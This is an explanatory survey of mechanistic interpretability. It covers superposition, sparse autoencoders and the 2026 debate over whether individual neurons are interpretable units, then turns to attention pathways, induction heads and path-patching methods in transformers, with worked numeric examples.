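Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can represent five features if the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction. Because the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, an active feature also produces a reading 0.31 times as strong for each of its two neighbours.

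| Feature | Direction | Reading when only feature 1 is active | Reading when features 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When one feature is active, a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 sets the readings of all inactive features to zero and leaves 0.69 for the active one. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the inactive feature 2 has the highest reading, and the same ReLU sets the readings of features 1 and 3 to zero.

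Whether the scheme works depends on how often features are active together. If each one is active 1% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more are active together on only 0.1% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs, and the scheme is useless. Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this one when their features are rare. The hypothesis seemed to suit language models because most things they have to represent appear in few sentences, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

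Neurons are harder to study if a network can pack features together in many almost equally good ways. The features that share a neuron then need not be related, and an analyst has to separate them before studying anything else.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for unpacking them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The encoder turns a list of activations x into feature activations f, and the decoder uses f to build an approximation of x:

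f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

W_enc has one row per feature, W_dec has one column per feature, and b_pre and b_enc are learned constants. Training typically minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of f, which pushes most features to zero on any given input.

The five arrows show how this can work. Suppose the encoder has the five directions as its rows, b_pre is 0 and every number in b_enc is −0.31. For x = (1, 0), the encoder returns (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the first column of the decoder is (1.45, 0), the decoder returns about (1, 0), since 0.69 × 1.45 is about 1. The encoder has turned two polysemantic neurons into five features with one meaning each.

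Language models gave researchers a further reason to abandon neurons. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale that ran up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about what it did. They found SAE features much easier to interpret. In the same year, OpenAI researchers used a language model to write descriptions of neurons and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting SAE features from models with billions of parameters.

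SAEs have problems of their own. The approximation x̂ never matches x exactly, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret but that may still affect the output. A feature for "car" in a small SAE may *split* into features for many kinds of car in a larger one. In *absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on certain inputs because a more specific one activates instead, so a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "short". Barez and colleagues also list features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when the same SAE is trained again from a different random start. The last problem matters because SAEs are meant to discover the units the model really uses. SAEs have also had mixed results in practice. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay hosted at Stanford, points out that they do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for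 steering models and detecting concepts in them.

Most work with SAEs assumes that a feature is a direction and that moving further along it means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a counterexample in ordinary language models. He trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered well towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt still thinks that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure. His result also raises a concern for explanations based on neurons. A neuron contributes its activation times a fixed list of outgoing weights, so a strong activation may have a different kind of effect from a weak one.

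### A verb and 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues asked whether neurons had ever been compared fairly with SAEs. Many earlier comparisons represented the MLP layer by its output to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's outgoing weights spread its contribution over all 4,096 dimensions of the stream, so a behaviour that depends on a few neurons can look as if it depends on thousands of units. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, after the nonlinearity.

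They tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each unit's contribution. The ranking used 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular noun and one with a plural. They then kept the highest-ranked units, mean-ablated all the others, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms on 40 new pairs.

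Each circuit received two scores, faithfulness and completeness. *Faithfulness* is (C − E) / (M − E), where C is the logit difference with only the circuit working normally, M is the logit difference of the full model, and E is the logit difference with every unit set to its average. *Completeness* uses the same formula, but C is measured with the circuit ablated and everything else working normally. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. If M is 5, E is 1 and the circuit alone gives 4.8, faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the network gives 1.2, completeness is 0.05.

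With a common attribution method, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A better method closed the gap with SAE circuits, and about 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the study counts each one separately at each token position, so a five-token prompt has more than two million candidates. Neurons also performed well when the researchers ranked them without paired sentences, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

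This is good evidence that the model depends on a small set of neurons for this task, but it doesn't show that anyone can describe them. The task is also narrow, since the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb in sentences built from templates. The graph covered only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb could still work as usual. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

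### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who is now at the AI interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks that he and his co-authors misread their evidence. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he re-examines the car detector that connects to dog neurons. If the network were storing its car feature in those neurons, some later component would have to read that combination back out, and he reports that none does. He now regards the connections as ordinary generalisation. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. This is some evidence for his view, although most circuit researchers stopped looking at individual neurons once they had SAEs.

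According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also reinterprets the neuron for cat faces and cars as responding to a V shape that the two share. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two images. It would be more convincing if it came with a prediction, such as that the neuron also fires on V shapes that aren't part of cats or cars.

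Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence, because the two accounts predict different results. If superposition explains polysemantic neurons, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered coarser categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for all kinds of cars, where a larger network would have many neurons for specific cars. In the last layer of the original network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, he rates 99–100% of last-layer neurons as easily interpretable. He concludes that faults in the old architecture produced most of the mess and that weak interpretability tools made it look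 worse. However, the experiments used image classifiers, and Cammarata rated the neurons himself, expecting them to be interpretable.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to new inputs related to ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its inputs were unrelated.

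For language models, he roughly estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in gated MLP layers can take strongly negative values as well as positive ones, and the two signs often occur on different inputs. If a neuron's two poles were independent, the 90% figure would mean that only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons would have two jobs unless the poles were related.

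### Goodfire's measurements

In November 2026 Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open *mixture-of-experts* model. Each MLP layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. The study covers all three conditions for a good unit.

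To find out what the model depends on, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of that pass's expert-neuron activations on each forward pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

They then asked whether each neuron has a role that someone could describe briefly. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into *modes* by these connections rather than by comparing the texts that activate it. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than any other. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Under this method, texts that look unrelated can count as one role if the network handles them in the same way, which is sensible when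 the goal is to explain the computation.

Finally, the researchers tested whether descriptions predict activity. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with the predicted ones. The predictions repaired 73% of the damage from ablation that such a replacement could have repaired, though only in the range of strong activations. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

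The comparison with random text inflates the 95% figure. A passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random page about cooking but much harder to tell from one about Utah, and a good description should make both distinctions possible. The figure also depends on a balanced test. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge errs 5% of the time in each direction, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flagged correctly. The simulation result is more impressive, because a vague description would not predict activations well enough to repair the model's output.

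### What counts as one job

Cammarata warns that his 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, such as whether two closely related idioms in different languages count as one. The threshold matters more than this caveat suggests. In the example with five arrows, the first neuron has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5. It appears to respond positively to only one feature if the threshold is 0.5, but to three if the threshold is lowered to 0.3. The example was constructed to have superposition, so finding only one feature among a neuron's strong activations doesn't rule superposition out.

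The ablation result doesn't rule out that the network packs unrelated features together, either. If a researcher sets that weak activation of 0.31 to zero when feature 2 is active, the reading for feature 2 drops only from 1 to about 0.90. So weak activations can have little effect on the output even in a network that packs unrelated features together.

The content of a neuron's weak activations is better evidence. If the network packed features arbitrarily, weak activations should be unrelated to strong ones. Cammarata says they are usually related. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His estimate that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures doesn't settle the question, because it comes from small samples and considers only strong activations. A fair test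 would ask raters to match weak activations to neurons without telling them which belong together. Without such a control, it is hard to know how much of the apparent relatedness is in the network and how much the observer reads into it.

### Tests by other researchers

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Goodfire had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and measured the rise in loss. inneratom-ai fixed the rise at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still went up, as it did in every family of ordinary ("dense")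 models.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers differ from the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed because the two studies measured different things. The 200 neurons determine the choice between "like" and "likes", while the 286,000 preserve the rest of the model's predictions about what might come next. Neurons can therefore be good units for explaining one narrow choice even if a full account of a single prediction would involve hundreds of thousands of them.

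Goodfire's own reduction is also a little smaller when the model's *shared expert* is counted. This expert processes every token, and the ablation left it untouched. Including it, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. A procedure that ranked all the neurons together could keep 12% and stay within the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the expert neurons' selectivity seems to come from sorting tokens into groups. The neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. This check has yet to be run on the model that Goodfire studied. inneratom-ai also plans to test the claim about 90% of neuron poles.

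All these results depend on the texts the researchers gave the models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people most want interpretability for unexpected situations, so descriptions of neurons should also hold on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave strangely. The essay also proposes a useful minimum standard, that a description should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

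The most useful support from outside Goodfire is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program. It describes neurons by what they write to the residual stream as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems polysemantic from its inputs, because it responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases, it raises the score of "John", as in the program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

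Shone and Dunlap found that neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still write different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons write only one concept. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

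*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. These results are respectable for units that need no extra training, and they suggest that the descriptions capture something real about what the neurons do.

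Some researchers remain unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which draws on coverage in MIT Technology Review, cites Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and he objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His objection is compatible with most of the evidence for neurons, because researchers could explain nearly every neuron correctly and still explain very little of what a network does.

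Goodfire also has money at stake, because it sells explanations of AI models and gains if people believe that models are easy to explain. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks between the company, which Anthropic has backed, and OpenAI's leaders. A second article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This financial interest is a reason to trust results more when outsiders have checked them, which is possible here because the weights of the Qwen models are public. So far the ablation result has held up, though with a less favourable number, while the figure of 90% rests mainly on Cammarata's judgement.

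### Overlap in the residual stream

Even if neurons are good units, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and they all write to a residual stream that holds only 4,096 numbers at each position, so their outgoing weights cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream has a much greater need for compression, and that superposition in both places would create so much noise that the work of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefit of compression. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. Goodfire developed that method, so the result is not independent support for Goodfire.

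Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the older view that neurons are polysemantic because models use superposition, but their main concern does not depend on this view. Two units that communicate through the residual stream have a *virtual weight* between them, which an analyst can calculate by multiplying what one unit writes by what the other reads. Because the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are units, many of these weights will be large by accident. Turner and colleagues call these *interference weights*, meaning connections that are useless or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Two units that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them, and an analyst who reads only the weights would mistake it for part of the mechanism.

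## Pathways between components

In neuroscience, a pathway is a route of nerve fibres that carries signals from one group of cells to another. For example, signals from the eye travel along the optic nerve to the thalamus, which relays them to the visual cortex. Anatomists can trace these fibres with dyes, and cutting them stops the signal. The components of a transformer all share the residual stream instead of having a separate fibre between each pair, so one component can affect a later one only if the later one reads directions that the earlier one writes.

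The virtual weight between two units measures this overlap. If an early neuron writes (2, 0, 1) to a stream three numbers long, a later component with input weights (1, 0, 3) receives 2 + 3 = 5 from it, and one with input weights (0, 5, 0) receives nothing. These amounts don't depend on how many layers lie in between. For larger components, Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier component's output weight matrix by the later one's input weight matrix. A head often reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so many pairs of heads can share the stream without affecting each other.

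### Expanding a model into paths

Elhage and colleagues worked out the pathways of small transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers. They also ignored biases and layer normalisation. If the analyst holds the attention weights at their values for one prompt, everything left in such a model is linear, and the analyst can multiply out the layers like brackets in algebra. For a model with two layers and one head in each, this gives

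(1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁

h₁ and h₂ stand for what the heads do to the stream, and 1 stands for the stream passing a layer unchanged. The four terms correspond to the four routes from the input to the logits: past both heads, through h₁ alone, through h₂ alone, and through h₁ and then h₂. Splitting the model into these routes is called *path expansion*. Each route begins with the embedding matrix W_E and ends with the matrix W_U, which produces the logits.

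The path that bypasses both heads is W_U W_E. It carries no information from other positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Each head also splits into two parts. From the stream x at each position, a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, using the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. It then computes

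score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) W_O W_V xⱼ

The softmax function turns the scores into weights. A head *attends* to position j when it gives that position a large weight. The query-key (QK) part, made of W_Q and W_K, determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value (OV) part, made of W_O and W_V, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position.

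In a one-layer model, a head's QK and OV parts each amount to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but single entries are easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV part makes "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". Since the OV part does not depend on which token is attending, the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Such mistakes were common in the models they studied, and anyone who knows how the head splits into these two parts can predict them from the weights.

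### Chains of heads

In a two-layer model, a later head can use an earlier head's output to compute its own queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In V-composition, the later head passes on information that the earlier head moved, so the pair behaves like a single extra head. For example, if each head attends one token back, together they move information from two tokens back. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends.

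To find out which heads compose, they multiplied the matrices along each path and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices. For K-composition from head 1 to head 2, the measure is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where the superscripts number the heads, W_QK combines the query and key matrices, W_OV combines the output and value matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the two-layer model they examined, K-composition from one particular first-layer head stood out. They later found a bug in the software behind their diagram. The corrected version kept this pathway but showed more composition elsewhere, so even a two-layer model with every weight known was less simple than it had looked.

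### The induction head, step by step

The pathway that stood out belongs to the *induction head*, which continues a repeated sequence. Given A B … A, it raises the logit of B. Take the four tokens A, B, C, A:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at each position attends one position back and copies the identity of that token into the stream. The position of B now carries the information "the previous token was A".
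2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at the last position from the current token, A. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.
3. The query matches the key at the position of B, so the head attends there.
4. The OV part copies the token at that position, and the logit of B rises.

If a match adds 5 to the attention score and everything else adds 0, the weights come out as follows:

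| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | previous token was A | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | C | previous token was B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | previous token was C | 0 | 0.007 |

Without the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0 and the induction head would put 0.25 of its attention on each position. The procedure works for any A and B, so the model does not need to have seen the pair in training.

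The effective connection is again a product of matrices. The part of the score that comes through the previous-token head is

(W_Q eᵢ) · (W_K W_OV eⱼ₋₁)

where e is a token's embedding and W_OV belongs to the previous-token head. This number should be large when token j − 1 is the same as token i. Elhage and colleagues checked this using the eigenvalues of the matrices, which are mostly positive when a matrix tends to match tokens with themselves. Every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying.

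The same behaviour can come from a different pathway. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of one in GPT-2. In this pathway, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its *position* into the residual stream. The induction head then uses that position in its query to attend to the next token. If algorithms are distinguished by the variables they track, this is a different algorithm, because it stores positions instead of previous tokens. An analyst could not tell which algorithm a model uses just from seeing it repeat sequences.

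### Evidence that induction heads exist and matter

Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a head's induction score as

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where N is the length of the sequence and a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. The token at position i first appeared at position i − N, so the score is the average weight on the token that came next. Random tokens ensure that the head cannot rely on familiar phrases. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), eight small open models had induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 expected by chance.

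Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads account for much of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict better as it receives more context. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. One-layer models, in which no head can feed another, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

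Two things that appear together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each key blend with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ becomes σ kⱼ + (1 − σ) kⱼ₋₁

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each head. The blend gives the keys what a previous-token head would otherwise have to deliver. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This is good evidence for the pathway, because it supplies the information without the usual sender. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They ran no ablations on their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

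Later ablations partly support the two-head account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences that they had to learn from the prompt. Removing all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing as many other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* found that ablating the top induction head in Pythia-70M changed the copying score by 1.41, but ablating the MLP layer next to it changed the score by 2.16, which suggests that the two-head account leaves out parts that real models need.

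The claim about in-context learning in general has fared worse. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Accuracy depended mainly on *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads score fairly high as both function-vector heads and induction heads, which had misled earlier studies. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from random ablations. Induction heads still mattered more for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, so researchers had been using "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend on different heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*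 (2026) reports the same division in three further models.

### Testing one edge

Ablating a previous-token head affects every later component that reads from it, so the result does not show which connection mattered. A component's *direct effect* goes straight from its output to the logits, and its *indirect effect* goes through later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the direct effect by swapping the component's contribution at the end of the residual stream, after all later components have read the original. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect of patching gives the indirect effect.

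*Path patching* isolates the edge between one component, the sender, and a later one, the receiver. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the Mary-and-John circuit:

1. Save the activations from an original and a contrasting prompt, as in ordinary activation patching.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the contrasting prompt, while holding the other heads at their original values. Save what the receiver would compute.
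3. Run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation in step 2, so their "direct path" between two heads can pass through MLP layers but not through another head.

Path patching can separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. Suppose patching head A lowers the logit difference by 3. A may affect the logits only through a later head B, or it may affect them directly while B reads from A and boosts the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two cases look identical when a researcher patches whole components. If patching only the direct path from A to the logits has no effect, A works through B. If it lowers the logit difference by 2, most of the effect is direct.

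Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their running example is a network with two functions, f₀ and f₁, whose outputs add to a stream. They rewrite it so that each path has its own copy of the input:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples its own and every copy is 1, the output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting x₃ to 0 lowers the output to 6, so the path through both functions contributes 6. The other three paths contribute 3, 2 and 1, and the four contributions add up to 12.

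They used this method to test the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model trained on web text. For every path outside the account, they replaced the input with unrelated text and measured how much the loss changed on each token. On their scale, 100% means the loss did not change, and 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

| Paths included | Behaviour explained |
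|---|---|
| The account with one previous-token head | 28.2% |
| Also, copies of the same tokens that arrive through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also, matches on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also, a tendency to repeat certain tokens whatever came before them | 73.5% |

The four-step explanation is correct in what it covers, but that is little more than a quarter of what these heads do on ordinary text, even though the model has only 16 heads. The score also measures only whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so an explanation can score perfectly while leaving out redundant parts.

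### Why a pathway has no fixed strength

Virtual weights are fixed, but how strongly a signal passes along a path depends on the input, partly because MLP layers are nonlinear. If f₁ in the network above is replaced with 3 ReLU(x − 2) and every copy of the input is 1, f₁ outputs 3 × ReLU(3 − 2) = 3. Setting either x₂ or x₃ to 0 reduces this output to 0, so each path appears to contribute 3, even though the two together contribute only 3. If every copy of the input is 2 instead, setting x₃ to 0 lowers the output by 12, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 6.

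Layer normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose that a component writes (3, 0) and that normalisation divides the stream by its length. If the other components write (0, 4), the length is 5 and the component's contribution shrinks to 0.6. If they write (0, 9), it shrinks to about 0.32, although the component still writes (3, 0).

Attention patterns change with every prompt, and they also distort the gradients that researchers use as a quick estimate of a path's importance. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives how a head's contribution S to a chosen output responds to one attention score:

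∂S/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (cⱼ − S)

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and cⱼ is what position j would contribute if it had all the attention. In the induction table, the weight on B is 0.98. If B contributes 1 and the other positions 0, S is also 0.98 and the gradient is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Multiplying this by the 5 points of score that come through the previous-token head gives an estimate that removing the head would lower S by about 0.1. Removing it actually lowers the weight on B, and therefore S, from 0.98 to 0.25, a drop of 0.73. The more a head concentrates its attention on one position, the less useful the gradient is for explaining why it attends there. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that induction heads would expose this problem.

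### Counting the paths

The number of paths is a separate obstacle. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as GPT-2 small, a path can pass through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer. That gives 13 options per layer and 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths. Testing a million per second would take about nine months. This counts only paths through values, with the attention patterns held fixed. Including each MLP layer as an optional step multiplies the total by 4,096, and the queries and keys of every head add more paths.

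A behaviour may depend on only a few of these routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes number ranges such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Keeping the paths through two attention heads recovered 72.8% of the behaviour, and keeping those through eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. Researchers have therefore developed search methods that find the important edges without testing every route.

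### Why a head attends where it does

Many analyses of language models hold the attention patterns fixed and trace only what the heads copy. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how little this can explain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With attention held fixed, the explanation is that the model wrote "Sally" because a head attended to the earlier "Sally", but this doesn't explain why the head attended there.

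Their method uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors. If an SAE rewrites the stream at both positions as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

where zᵢ is the activation of a feature at the query position, zⱼ is the activation of a feature at the key position, and sᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. If two features have activations of 2 and 1.5 and their sᵢⱼ is 1, the pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also include the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

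In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the feature for "Mary" at the query position interacted with a feature for "token after Mary" at the key position, as the account of induction predicts. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions also raised the attention score, so two pathways led to the same token. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on the key side of certain heads in the "Sally" prompt, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. They had to suppress these features in 3–10% of all heads, partly because other heads compensate.

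Kamath and colleagues insert SAE features at every layer so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads, which avoids counting long chains of heads. But effects through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studies what single heads in the same model do across many texts. One head performs induction on rhymes. From "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because its QK part matches the vowel sound instead of the token. Its OV part then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

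Another head showed K-composition in a much messier example. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The tokens alone could not explain this attention. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head tends to attend between a country and something that does not belong to it. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

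A head can also serve several unrelated pathways. One head that Luger and colleagues studied helps measure the width of a line, connects the pieces of long words, and connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Feature pairs suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

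Other groups are looking for smaller units within the query-key part. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable low-dimensional subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B and divides attention scores among them. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals, written by earlier components, that cause a head to attend to a token.

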